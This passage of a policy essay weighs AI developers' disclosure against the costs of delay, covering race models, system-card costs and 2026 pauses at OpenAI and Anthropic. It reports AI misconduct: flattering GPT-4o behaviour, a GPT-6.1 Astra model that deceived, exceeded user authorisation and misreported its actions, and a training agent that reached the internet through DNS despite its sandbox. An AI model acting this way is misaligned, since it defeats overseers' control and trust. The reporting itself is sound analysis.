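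That makes the leak better evidence for openness than the exit agreements. It concerned Anthropic's strategy, and critics saw the draft while the company could still change it. They also had the text, so they could object to particular clauses instead of guessing at the company's motives.

### Is the record remarkable?

Wiblin calls the record of outside pressure on AI companies "pretty remarkable" given the modest effort behind it. By outside pressure, he means the combined work of employees who object, journalists who investigate and experts who explain what a company has done wrong. Their effort has been small compared with the companies' resources, and the OpenAI and Anthropic cases show that a single article can get results in days.

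People remember the campaigns that worked, but nobody has kept a list of the failures. Suppose critics object to 40 decisions in a year and companies reverse four of them. Pressure has then worked 10 percent of the time, but someone who hears only about the four reversals will think it nearly always works. These figures are hypothetical because nobody has counted the real ones. A fair assessment would need a list of decisions drawn up before anyone knew how the companies would respond.

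In the successful cases, the developer also lost little by giving way. OpenAI gave up a contract term, and Anthropic offered to redraft a proposal that had not become law. Neither had to cancel a training run or lose months of revenue.

OpenAI's sycophancy episode is a partial exception. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, then its main ChatGPT model, and users soon noticed that it flattered them and agreed with almost anything. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. It then published an unusually frank account of its decision to release the update, admitting that some expert testers had felt something was off but that it had gone ahead because other test results looked good. It promised that problems with a model's behaviour could in future block a launch even when other test results were good.

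This explanation is close to what supporters of disclosure want, because it includes the objection and the reason for overruling it. But the explanation did not cause the reversal, which came first. Users had already seen the fault. They would have found it much harder to notice a dangerous flaw that did not show in conversation, or a flaw in a model the company used only internally.

Wiblin's claim seems right for decisions that are cheap to reverse. For expensive ones the record is too thin to support it.

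### Mines and restaurants

Other industries have much better data, because governments required some companies to disclose information and economists could compare them with companies that did not have to. In 2010 the Dodd-Frank Act required mine owners that file reports with the US securities regulator to include their safety records in those reports. The records were already public on another government website, so the law only put them in front of a different audience. *The Real Effects of Mandated Information on Social Responsibility in Financial Reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2017) compared the affected mines with mines whose owners did not file such reports. Citations for safety violations fell by 11 percent, injuries by 13 percent and labour productivity by about 0.9 percent.

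These numbers are useful for the dispute over AI because they measure both a safety gain and a small loss of speed. But the injuries were already on record, and disclosure changed who was likely to see them.

The effects of disclosure are easy to overestimate, as research on restaurant hygiene grades shows. Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display letter grades in 1998, and Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, estimated that this cut hospital admissions for foodborne illness by about 20 percent. Supporters of disclosure cited the finding for years. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) re-examined it with better data in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* and found that a huge salmonella outbreak had struck Southern California before grading began, so illness would have fallen afterwards anyway. Neighbouring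 counties that had not changed their grading showed the same apparent improvement. Daniel Ho now sits on the advisory board of the Transparency Index.

Neither industry is a close match for frontier AI. An injury means much the same at every mine, so investors can easily compare owners. A board's reasons for accepting a risk are hard to express as a number, and there are too few frontier developers for a statistical comparison. The mining result shows that compulsory disclosure can change conduct when the facts are countable and the readers have money at stake. A developer's explanation of a training run is not easily counted, but disclosure could also cover simpler facts that are, such as the number of days between the last safety test and the release.

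### Who can act on what they learn

In the cases where disclosure mattered, it may have worked because readers could act on what they learned, because the company's staff cared, or because the law required it.

The cases fit the first explanation best. OpenAI's employees could leave, ChatGPT's users could complain or stop paying, and members of Congress could refuse to sponsor Anthropic's bill. OpenAI also abandoned its plan to end its nonprofit's control after talks with two state attorneys general who could have challenged the plan. The Index scores also support this explanation. In 2025, companies that sell mainly to other businesses averaged 68 points, while those that sell to both businesses and consumers averaged 30. Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers demand more information because they take on some of the model's risks. This evidence is suggestive at best, because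 the first group has only four companies and one of them, Amazon, scored 39.

Staff are the most important readers of this kind, at least for now. Zvi said he hurried to publish *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* partly so that Anthropic's employees could look into the draft and ask questions. But it is unclear how much they influenced the company's response, and employees are easier to intimidate than customers or regulators. OpenAI recently dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, at simultaneous meetings. Wiblin says the company gave each a different, weak reason and later referred to a larger breach of trust without explaining it. He cites Wall Street Journal reporting that traces the dismissals to a leak investigation. Outsiders cannot check whether OpenAI had good grounds, and colleagues who are considering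 speaking up may decide not to risk it.

OpenAI's experience also shows the limits of publication. David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports that the company published with each major launch, resigned. In an essay that Zvi quotes in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, Robinson wrote that AI companies were not nearly careful enough and that specific rules or new laws would not be sufficient without a change of culture. OpenAI published the system card that Robinson wrote for its Astra model and released the model, though Zvi thinks the card was full of alarming findings for anyone who read it closely.

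The evidence that legal requirements change what developers do is promising but recent. The Code of Practice accompanying the EU's AI Act lists harmful manipulation among the serious risks of advanced models, and Google added that risk to its own safety framework. Wan and colleagues read this as an effect of the Code, although one of them, Rishi Bommasani, helped write the Code. Google made the change before the EU could impose penalties, so the prospect of enforcement may have been enough. However, the change affected only which risks Google says it will consider.

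Compulsory publication solves the problem that the missing system cards exposed, because the law, rather than the company, defines what counts as a frontier model. It does less about a developer that publishes on time and then disregards what it published, so the audits Illinois has added to its disclosure rules may matter more than the rules themselves. By contrast, Anthropic's leaked draft had stronger transparency provisions but weaker government enforcement than the FRONTIER Act, according to Zvi's comparison.

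## Does openness slow a race or speed it up?

Disclosure can also change what rivals do. A company that learns how close a competitor is may relax, or it may cut its safety testing to stay ahead. Economists and political scientists have modeled this formally and reached different answers, largely because their models differ in what gets disclosed.

| What a developer discloses | Example | What a rival can do with it |
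|---|---|---|
| A finding | A training method that makes a skill cheaper to produce | Use it |
| A capability level | An unreleased model's score on a hacking test | Work out how far ahead or behind it is |
| A plan or a reason | The start date of a training run, or why the board accepted a risk | Predict what the developer will do next |

### Knowing how close a rival is

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between n teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, which is a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to each of the other teams, while a disaster is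 worth 0 to everyone. The enmity between teams, e, runs from 0 (they don't mind who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster).

The size of µ determines how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. If µ is 0.5, a team that drops every precaution beats any fully careful rival, however skilled. If µ is 10, recklessness rarely makes up for a lack of skill.

Suppose the teams can all see one another's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. If the leader's safety level is s, the runner-up can overtake only by cutting its own to just below s − Δ. Winning would then be worth about s − Δ to the runner-up, while letting the leader win would be worth s(1 − e). The leader can raise s until these two values are equal, at s = Δ/e, without giving the runner-up a reason to overtake. If e is 1 and the lead is 0.1, the leader's safety level is 0.1 and the chance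 of disaster is 90 percent.

A team that knows only its own capability chooses s = c/(en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1. It takes more care the more capable it is, however close the runner-up happens to be. If teams don't even know their own capabilities, they all choose s = µ/(en), again up to 1. These choices are Nash equilibria, meaning that no team could do better by changing only its own choice. For two teams, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

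| Enmity (e) | Range of skill (µ) | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know everyone's capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Knowing rivals' capabilities makes the race more dangerous in the top two rows. When teams know only their own capability, the winner takes risks only if it is weak, and a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too. When all capabilities are public, even a very strong winner takes risks if the runner-up is close behind. Close races are more common than races in which every team is weak, at least when capability varies a lot. In the bottom row, capability varies less, so weak winners are common and full knowledge makes the race safer.

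Developers today know their own capabilities and can test their rivals' released models, so ignorance is no longer an option. They mostly cannot see their rivals' unreleased models. The choice is therefore between the last two columns, and the theoretical model gives no general answer there.

It also assumes that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, allow for luck in a race between two states. The chance that state i beats state j is

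P(i wins) = e^(m × kᵢ) / (e^(m × kᵢ) + e^(m × kⱼ))

In this formula, e is the mathematical constant (about 2.718), not enmity, and k is a state's capability minus its safety level. The decisiveness of the race, m, measures how much a small lead matters. When m is 0, both states are equally likely to win, and when m is very large, the leader almost always wins, as in the earlier model. At m = 6, a lead of 0.1 gives a 65 percent chance of winning.

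When states learn each other's capabilities, they compete less if they are far apart and cut their precautions if they are close. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the cut in precautions outweighs the drop in competition only in very decisive races. In their example, making capabilities public lowers the risk when m, the measure of decisiveness, is below about 6 and raises it when m is higher.

The commercial race between developers seems fairly indecisive, because first place in the rankings keeps changing hands and not all customers switch when it does. Publishing capability levels would therefore probably reduce the danger. But if the first developer to reach recursive self-improvement could keep the others from catching up, that race could be much more decisive, and publishing capability levels could do harm.

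Learning that the gap is large doesn't always calm a race either. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe model how a laggard decides whether to use a risky technology. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe the result as showing that a wider gap lowers the risk between mild rivals but raises it between bitter ones. A bitter rival that learns it is far behind may gamble on the risky technology. This is a bigger worry between hostile states than between two San Francisco companies.

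### What a month of delay is worth

In those models safety is a single choice. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, asks instead how fast developers go and why. Three developers pass through a "takeoff period", which begins with a model that automates machine-learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer chooses a fixed share, x, of its computing power for capability research. Another 5 percent goes to safety research, and the rest serves customers.

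A catastrophe at any of the three ruins them all. The danger at any moment, or hazard, is

λ = [h(F) + k(F) × (speed of progress)] × e^(−S)

F is the capability of the developer's best model. The term h(F) is the danger of having such a model in use, which accumulates for as long as the developer has it. The term k(F) is the danger of training a stronger one, which accumulates with each gain in capability. S is the stock of safety knowledge, which reduces both dangers. A year of safety research at the usual rate cuts the hazard at every later stage to about 36 percent of what it would have been. Summing λ over the whole period gives the cumulative hazard, H, and the probability of catastrophe is P = 1 − e^(−H). A probability of 75 percent corresponds to an H of about 1.39.

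Slowing down therefore has a benefit and a cost. Developers reach each level of capability knowing more about safety, but they also spend more months exposed to danger along the way. How many more months depends on the arrival formula:

e^(γT) = 1 + (x₀/x)^ε × (e^(γT₀) − 1)

T is the length of the takeoff period in months when a developer uses the research share x. The reference case has a share x₀ of 50 percent and a period T₀ of 18 months. The exponent ε is one half, so quadrupling the computing power for research only doubles the pace of research. Research capacity grows at the rate γ and doubles every year, so e^(γT) equals 2^(T/12).

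Suppose a developer halves its research share from 50 to 25 percent. In the 18-month reference case, 2^(18/12) − 1 is 1.83. Halving the share multiplies this by the square root of 2, which gives 2.59, so the developer needs the T at which 2^(T/12) − 1 equals 2.59. That is about 22.1 months. Halving the share lengthens the period by only about four months because the slower developer does its later research on more chips. If computing power did not grow, the period would be about 25.5 months.

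Gan defines the value of a month, V, as the reduction in cumulative hazard, H, from one more month of delay. It equals the extra hazard from a small increase in x divided by the months that increase saves. At a 50 percent research share, V is 0.083. If all three developers waited another month, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 to about 73 percent.

### Why developers in the model do not wait

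Each developer tries to maximise its expected payoff:

U = e^(−H̄) × e^(−rT) × (Πp + B)

H̄ is the average of the three developers' cumulative hazards, so the first term is the chance that everyone survives. The second term discounts the payoff for delay at a rate r of 0.25 percent a month. Π is the value of a commercial prize that one developer will win, p is this developer's chance of winning it, and B is the company's value without it.

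Arriving early raises p. Each month of head start multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by e^κ, where κ, the sensitivity of the contest, is 0.075, so a year's head start multiplies them by about 2.5. A developer a year ahead of two rivals who are level with each other would win 55 percent of the time, compared with a third if all three were level.

A developer accepts another month of delay only if V reaches a certain hurdle. Under a common rule for all three, the hurdle is just r. The prize goes to someone whatever the pace, so the developers as a group lose only a month's discount by waiting. A developer on its own is harder to persuade, for two reasons. It counts only a third of the hazard that its speed adds, because its rivals bear the rest, and Gan calls this the hazard externality. It also loses ground in the contest. With N developers, and with the prize making up a share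 π of the industry's total value, the hurdle becomes

Nr + κ(N − 1)π = 3 × 0.25% + 7.5% × 2 × 0.5 = 8.25%

That is 33 times the hurdle under a common rule. The table shows the result of each hurdle, including two hypothetical cases with only one of the two forces.

| Situation | Hurdle (% a month) | Research share | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing, with both forces | 8.3 | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
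| Contest only: each developer counts all the hazard it adds | 2.75 | 3.1% | about 37 months | 33% |
| Hazard externality only: speed doesn't affect who wins | 0.75 | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.25 | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The contest's share of the gap between 75 and 6 percent depends on which force Gan removes first. Removing the contest first lowers the probability to 12 percent, which closes 91 percent of the gap. If Gan removes the hazard externality first, the probability falls to 33 percent, and removing the contest then closes the remaining 39 percent of the gap. The order matters because the forces multiply each other, so a developer that ignores two thirds of the danger needs only a third as much reason to hurry.

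Gan repeats the exercise with a lower assumed risk, in which racing carries a 25 percent probability of catastrophe.

| Share of the gap that the contest explains | Racing risk of 75% | Racing risk of 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Contest removed first | 91% | 69% |
| Contest removed second | 39% | 20% |
| Average of the two orders | 65% | 44% |

Rivalry for the prize is the main reason for the speed at the higher risk, while at the lower risk the main reason, on average, is that developers ignore harm to one another. A policy that only removed the reward for arriving early would not make developers account for that harm.

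### Where 18 and 69 months come from

These inputs are scenarios, not estimates. The 18 months and the 75 percent come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. Gan also assumes that racing developers put half their computing power into research, and sets κ so that they would choose that share. The model therefore assumes rather than shows that a race would take 18 months, and calculates how long the same developers would take under a common rule. If the race takes 36 months instead, they would take 84 months under the common rule.

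Gan's breakdown doesn't work for some plausible inputs. If the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months, or the probability of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12 percent, no value of κ makes developers choose a 50 percent research share. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers report median risks of 5 to 10 percent. Those surveys don't assume a full-speed takeoff, so the comparable figure should be higher, but someone who thinks a full-speed takeoff carries a 10 percent risk cannot use the breakdown.

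The case for delay also depends on safety research making progress. If safety knowledge did not grow over time, waiting would only prolong the exposure, and even a common rule would not slow anyone down. Gan also assumes that the danger ends when the takeoff period does.

The common rule's research share, 0.06 percent, is close to a complete halt. This loses the developers no revenue because the payoff formula leaves out what customers pay them in the meantime. Real companies depend on that money, and most of Anthropic's comes from recent models, so developers would presumably agree on a faster pace in practice. Gan also calculates the best common rule that delays arrival by no more than 12 months. Under that rule, the takeoff period lasts 30 months and the probability of catastrophe is 47 percent. This is a reduction of 28 percentage points, compared with 69 under the rule without that limit.

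A common rule in this sense is also not the best rule for society. It maximises the developers' joint value and leaves out what the public would gain from better AI or lose in a catastrophe.

### If every finding were public at once

Gan then supposes that each developer publishes its capability findings as soon as it has them. All three then work from one shared frontier, whose pace depends on their average research share. Any advance moves everyone's arrival date equally, so no developer can get ahead by going faster. The hazard externality also disappears, because one developer's extra research makes all three arrive earlier by the same small amount and adds to the one hazard they share. Its private gain and private risk therefore stay in the same proportion as the industry's. Each developer stops where V equals r, as it would under a common rule.

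This is nearly the opposite of Bostrom's argument that shared algorithms bring more teams to the frontier together and make them hurry. The two can be reconciled because Bostrom's teams can still get ahead through computing power, data or skipped precautions, while in Gan's ideal case no one gains by going faster. Openness that helps rivals catch up but leaves them something to race for could have the effect Bostrom feared. Gan's figures support this. With two developers racing separately, the research share is 11 percent and the probability of catastrophe is 53 percent. The probability rises to 75 percent with three developers and 81 percent with four. In this model, publishing enough to bring a fourth company to the frontier, but not enough to end the contest, would raise the probability of catastrophe.

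Real publication falls short of the ideal in three ways. First, it usually comes late, which gives the developer a head start. By Gan's formula, a three-month head start raises a developer's odds against a rival by about a quarter. Second, developers keep some research private, and any private advance gives its developer an edge. The temptation to withhold would be strong, since a company could keep one good idea to itself and still read everyone else's. Third, foreign developers would read the findings too. Gan leaves them out of the model, but Chinese developers are close enough behind American ones that policymakers could hardly ignore them.

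Today's open-weight releases give rivals the finished model but not most of the findings that produced it.

Leaders could also share selectively, in exchange for concessions from laggards. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) model a bargain in which a laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries with civilian nuclear technology while checking that they don't build weapons. When the rewards for being first are high, the bargain holds only if the gap between the rivals is neither too small nor too large. The gap between American developers may be too small for such a bargain to hold.

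### Auditing safety and limiting speed

Gan applies the model to the White House Accord, which calls for safety audits but doesn't limit speed. Each developer can still choose its research share and gains as much as before from arriving earlier, so the race continues at the same pace.

The audits might still lower the risk by making developers take more care. Gan tests this by raising every developer's safety share from 5 to 25 percent, which cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75 to about 54 percent. But the developers respond to the lower danger by racing harder, and put all their remaining computing power into research. With the same safety share and a common rule on speed, the probability would be 4 percent. If audits instead made safety research more productive, developers would offset between 26 and 34 percent of the gain by speeding up. The model cannot predict how well audits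 would work, but it implies that good ones would leave the incentive to hurry in place.

One developer's restraint achieves much less than a common rule. If one of the three cuts its research to the common rule's 0.06 percent, its two rivals reduce theirs only from 50 to 35 percent. The probability of catastrophe falls to 57 percent, and this reduction is 27 percent of what the same limit would achieve if it bound all three. A milder limit adopted by one developer achieves a similar fraction of its potential effect. If one developer cuts its share to 10 percent, the probability falls to 68 percent, compared with 52 percent if all three do so.

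Rivals may respond to a small cut by slowing down or speeding up, depending on how large the prize is compared with B, each company's value without it. They slow down a little if the prize is large, because they are already more likely to win, and speed up if it is small. Gan's baseline is exactly on the boundary between the two cases.

Gan concludes that a voluntary pledge to slow down would not hold, since each developer would gain by breaking it. But the developers in Gan's model choose their research share once and never revise it, so they cannot promise to slow down only for as long as the others do. A pledge between real companies would depend on that kind of promise.

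### Hidden models and secret sprints

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). Safety advances at a constant speed g between 0 and 1. A disaster can happen only while the more capable firm is ahead of safety, and the risk grows with the gap. A firm's profit rises with its own capability at a rate α and falls with its rival's at a smaller rate β. The firms are pacing when both advance at speed g, level with safety.

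Whether they can keep this up without a law depends on how dangerous racing is. Fudenberg and Koh summarise the danger as an effective hazard, the constant level of risk that would make racing exactly as profitable as it is under the actual, changing risk. If the effective hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is so profitable that no promise to pace can last. If it is above (1 − g)α, a firm does better to slow down for a while even if its rival never will. Between the two cutoffs, either racing or pacing can last, because each firm will do what it expects the other to do. With g at 0.5, α at 2 and β at 1, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.

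In the middle range, firms keep pacing because each threatens to race if it sees the other speed up. The threat works less well if a firm can hide its progress. Suppose a firm's internal models become visible only after a lag, L. A firm that secretly moves at full speed from the start of the lag gains a lead of L × (1 − g) before its rival can respond, and it keeps that lead in the race that follows. Kokotajlo guessed that companies wait three to nine months before announcing a new capability. With g at 0.5, that lag would allow a secret lead of six weeks to four and a half months, which is at least as long as the leads between the top US developers today.

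For each set of conditions in the middle range, pacing lasts only up to a certain lag. Beyond that, a developer gains more by sprinting in secret than by continuing to cooperate. Shortening the lag helps, and Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an embedded evaluator such as METR could do this. The evaluator would have to report how capable a developer's internal models are, but not how the developer built them. METR's November estimate of how fast Anthropic's research was moving comes close to such a report. But it would support pacing only if Anthropic's rivals published the same kind of figure, and a delay of several months in the evaluator's reporting would remove much of the benefit.

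Transparency has limits in this model too. When the effective hazard is low, no amount of transparency makes pacing last, and when the hazard is high, pacing can survive without it. In the middle range, transparency makes pacing possible but doesn't guarantee it, because two firms that expect each other to race will still race, however well they can see each other.

Expectations matter even more in Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026), where a firm that stops development can never restart and its rival learns of the stop only after a random delay. If the news travels slowly enough, endless racing becomes self-enforcing, because a firm that stopped would fall too far behind before its rival noticed and followed. Faster news solves this problem as long as each firm knows the other is rational.

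Two firms that each suspect the other will never stop might still both stop at an agreed moment. But if news travels fast, each loses little by continuing until it has proof that the other has stopped, and if both wait for proof, neither stops. More transparency can therefore prevent an agreement that would have been possible with less. In the paper's numerical example, this happens only when each firm thinks its rival is at least 88 percent likely never to stop. Even then, fast enough news usually makes stopping worthwhile again.

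Fudenberg and Koh recall that in January 2026 Hassabis said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor also paused, and that Amodei agreed. If the two men believe each other, their companies are well outside the range in which transparency backfires.

### Promises, reasons and beliefs about the danger

Fudenberg and Koh want disclosure of what a firm has already done. Announced plans are harder to trust, because a developer that intends to sprint has good reason to say it will not. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) studies a similar problem between two states. One is about to gain a decisive advantage through AI, and only it knows whether it would use that advantage to violate the other's sovereignty. The paper adapts an older type of model in which a country tries to prove that it would fight if challenged. Here, the country tries to prove that it would hold back.

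In models of this kind, a statement that has no consequences for the speaker carries little information, because an aggressive state would make it too. The statement becomes believable when making it or going back on it would hurt an insincere party. An AI developer gives weak evidence of restraint by publishing the start date of its next training run, and much stronger evidence by letting an evaluator confirm each month that the run has not begun. A rival will tend to believe a plan to go faster without such proof, so announcing one could start the race that the rival feared.

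None of these models includes a developer's reasons for a decision. Publishing a reason that reveals how capable an unreleased system is would have the same effect as disclosing its capability level directly. Other reasons would mainly affect what rivals believe about the danger. The models assume that all firms agree about the hazard, but real developers do not. If a published safety case convinced two rivals that racing was more dangerous than they had thought, it could raise the effective hazard above the lower cutoff and make pacing possible. A reassuring safety case could do the reverse, even if it was honest.

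Dangers that never go away are an exception. In an extension of *Racing to Ruin*, the risk a firm has created persists after it stops, and safety progress never reduces it. Raising the risk then prolongs the race, because firms that may be ruined anyway have less to protect by stopping. Publishing alarming evidence is therefore more likely to slow developers down if they also have reason to think that safety research can reduce the risk.

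## What disclosure and delay have cost developers

In the race models, each developer chooses how long to delay. Anthropic and OpenAI made several such choices in 2026 and told the public how long they had waited and why, so it is now possible to compare some actual delays with actual leads. A company can also explain a decision, or let outsiders examine it, without delaying a release, and it can delay without doing either. Disclosure is usually the smaller burden, since it takes staff time and perhaps a few days before a launch, while holding a model back takes weeks or months.

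### The work behind a system card

Developers don't usually publish the hours that go into a system card, so an estimate of its cost has to start from its length. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4 was 120 pages long, according to *When an AI model misbehaves, the public deserves to know* (Goldman, 2025). If drafting, checking and legal review take three working days a page, the card took 360 person-days, or 12 working days for a team of 30. At $4,000 per person per day, that is about $1.4 million. Anthropic took in that much every 12 minutes at its August 2026 revenue rate. Even if this estimate is ten times too low, the card cost about two hours of revenue.

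Time limits disclosure more than money does. The people who can write accurately about a model's faults are mostly the ones who test it, and they can't test the final version until it exists. But they can start drafting the model card from earlier versions, so writing it should delay a launch only by the days needed to finish the text after the last important result. The tests take longer, but a careful developer would run them even if it published nothing.

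OpenAI already writes safety cases for its own use. Hindustan Times' *Sam Altman reveals ‘two ways AI progress could go very badly’* reports that the company prepares explicit ones before some large training runs. Altman acknowledged that safety cases, evaluations and monitoring take time and resources, but said they were well worth it. Writing a safety case for its own executives is most of the work a company would need to do to publish one.

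### How long testers get

Outside testers often work between the end of training and the launch, when a hurried developer can save the most time. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had given some testers of its o3 model less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some dangerous capabilities were found only two months into testing. OpenAI replied that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly through automation.

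Efficiency may explain some of the change, but the UK's AI Security Institute could not properly test GPT-5.5's final safeguards before launch. Another week might have been enough. A week of testing would use up a sixth of a six-week lead, while six months would use up any lead that a US developer now has over its nearest rival.

Inspecting a company as a whole doesn't have to delay a launch. METR worked inside Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026, according to techtrenches.dev, a blog that is critical of the company. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in the middle of that stay and Fable 5.2 eleven days after it ended.

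OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on November 16. thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that one of them, Apollo Research, will have six people inside the company for four months. OpenAI's staff will have to answer their questions and check drafts for confidential material. If Apollo wants to publish an employee's statement that it cannot establish independently, OpenAI must first formally attest to it. This work takes up researchers' time, but their colleagues can prepare a launch meanwhile.

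### Late cards and early launches

If writing a model card delays a launch, companies that published theirs late should have gained some time. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 25, 2025, about three weeks before it published the model's first card. Around then, Tulsee Doshi, who led the Gemini product team, told TechCrunch that Google was launching models more often to keep up with the industry. In this case, late publication coincided with a faster schedule.

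If Google had waited for the model card, it would have released the model in mid-April. If xAI had waited for its card, it would have launched Grok 4 on August 20 instead of July 9. Google therefore saved at most three weeks by not waiting, and xAI at most six. Both probably saved much less, because a team finishes a document sooner when a launch depends on it. Anthropic, for example, had its long Opus 4 card ready at launch.

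### Finished models that stayed inside

Anthropic's limited release of Claude Mythos was the longest of the 2026 delays. According to techtrenches.dev, Amodei wrote on X in October that the company had held the model back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". In his November essay, he wrote that Anthropic has sacrificed revenue or part of its lead many times.

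Anthropic announced in April that Mythos was too dangerous for general release, so the public learned of the delay when it was about half over. From then on, anyone could see that the model was not on general sale. The only evidence for the first two months of the delay is Anthropic's own claim that it could have released the model in February.

The claimed cost is plausible because most of Anthropic's revenue comes from models less than six months old, and four months is two thirds of that period. But Anthropic was back in first place on the Artificial Analysis index in November, so whatever it lost did not keep it behind for long, though it might have been further ahead without that loss.

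OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra on September 28, shortly before a planned October launch. The model was more deceptive in internal tests than its predecessor, went beyond what users had authorised and sometimes misreported what it had done, according to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that "there's a trade-off" in anything to do with safety and alignment.

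OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra at a bad time for the company. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* notes that Anthropic launched Sonnet 5.5 on the same day and that OpenAI's annual developer conference was about to begin. If OpenAI had mainly wanted publicity for its caution, it would probably have chosen another week. OpenAI planned to keep the base model and train it further, so it did not lose all the work. It released another flagship in mid-November. If that model replaced GPT-6.1 Astra, the decision delayed OpenAI's flagship release by roughly 15 to 45 days, depending on when in October Astra would have launched.

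The US government imposed other delays that summer. Fortune (2026) reported in July that Anthropic had suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that officials had forced OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reported that the administration wanted to approve access to OpenAI's model customer by customer. Because the government restricted both companies, the delays put each at less of a disadvantage to the other than waiting alone would have. A common rule should have the same effect, though Fortune noted that officials were acting with few rules and little transparency.

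### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI halted training twice in three months, according to Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026). The first halt followed the break-in at Hugging Face in July. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models that OpenAI meant to release. In this stage of training, a model practises tasks and is rewarded for good results. On August 18, OpenAI's largest planned run was still on hold, as were many other jobs that engineers had yet to move to more secure systems.

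OpenAI wrote that the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". It did not give a total, but it estimated that its new monitoring system uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the model activity it watches. Brockman later said that the company had paused a quarter of its production engineering projects during a security sprint, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*. OpenAI would have faced these expenses and delays even if it had kept the work secret. They come from making development safer, so attributing them to transparency would greatly overstate the burden of transparency on developers.

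During the same period OpenAI slowed its work on GPT-6 Astra. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported on August 7 that the company could not rule out "critical" hacking ability, the highest level in its safety framework, and would expand its testing before any release. *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) reported that OpenAI released the model on September 3. A developer can evidently announce a slowdown and still launch within four weeks. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much time it lost without knowing the original launch date.

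OpenAI explained its September pause in more detail. On September 20, an agent in training found that its environment could reach the public internet through the domain name system, which translates web addresses into numerical ones. The agent used this connection to question an outside chatbot. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* reports that the run continued for about two and a half hours after a human reviewer acknowledged an alert. OpenAI's safety case had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet. The company abandoned that model and then paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models.

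The public heard about the pause on September 25. According to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI resumed training on October 1 and said the pause had lasted 11 days. Eleven days before October 1 is September 20, when OpenAI stopped only the affected run, so the wider pause may have been shorter.

OpenAI gave its full account of the resumption on October 23, in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. For 22 days after the resumption, a rival that relied on these announcements could have believed OpenAI was still paused. In Fudenberg and Koh's terms, this is a reporting lag, and it lasted twice as long as the pause. Such a lag makes it hard for companies to slow down in response to one another.

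OpenAI's September pause had some benefits. The company set teams of agents to attack its own defences and repaired the weaknesses they found. The agents also found a flaw in Brotli, a data compression tool that much web software uses, and its maintainers released updated versions after OpenAI disclosed the flaw. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research had found other weaknesses earlier in the year and had not verified OpenAI's fixes for those. Outsiders have no way to measure how much the pause set OpenAI back against its competitors, but the company said on November 30 that it had come at a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

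### Anthropic's six weeks and 14 days

Anthropic postponed pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, from November to January. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the delay is at least six weeks and is meant to improve alignment and protection against theft of the model's weights. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision. The company is also moving more than 100 additional employees, including senior technical leaders, to safety projects. If they stay there, the move could slow capabilities work more than the postponement does, because many of them would otherwise be making models more capable.

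Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date, as techtrenches.dev points out, and Anthropic alone decides when its safeguards are good enough to begin. The blog still accepts that the company postponed something. Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that it had delayed pretraining "for more than a month", and a false statement there would carry legal risk. The prospectus is good evidence of a delay, but it doesn't confirm the dates.

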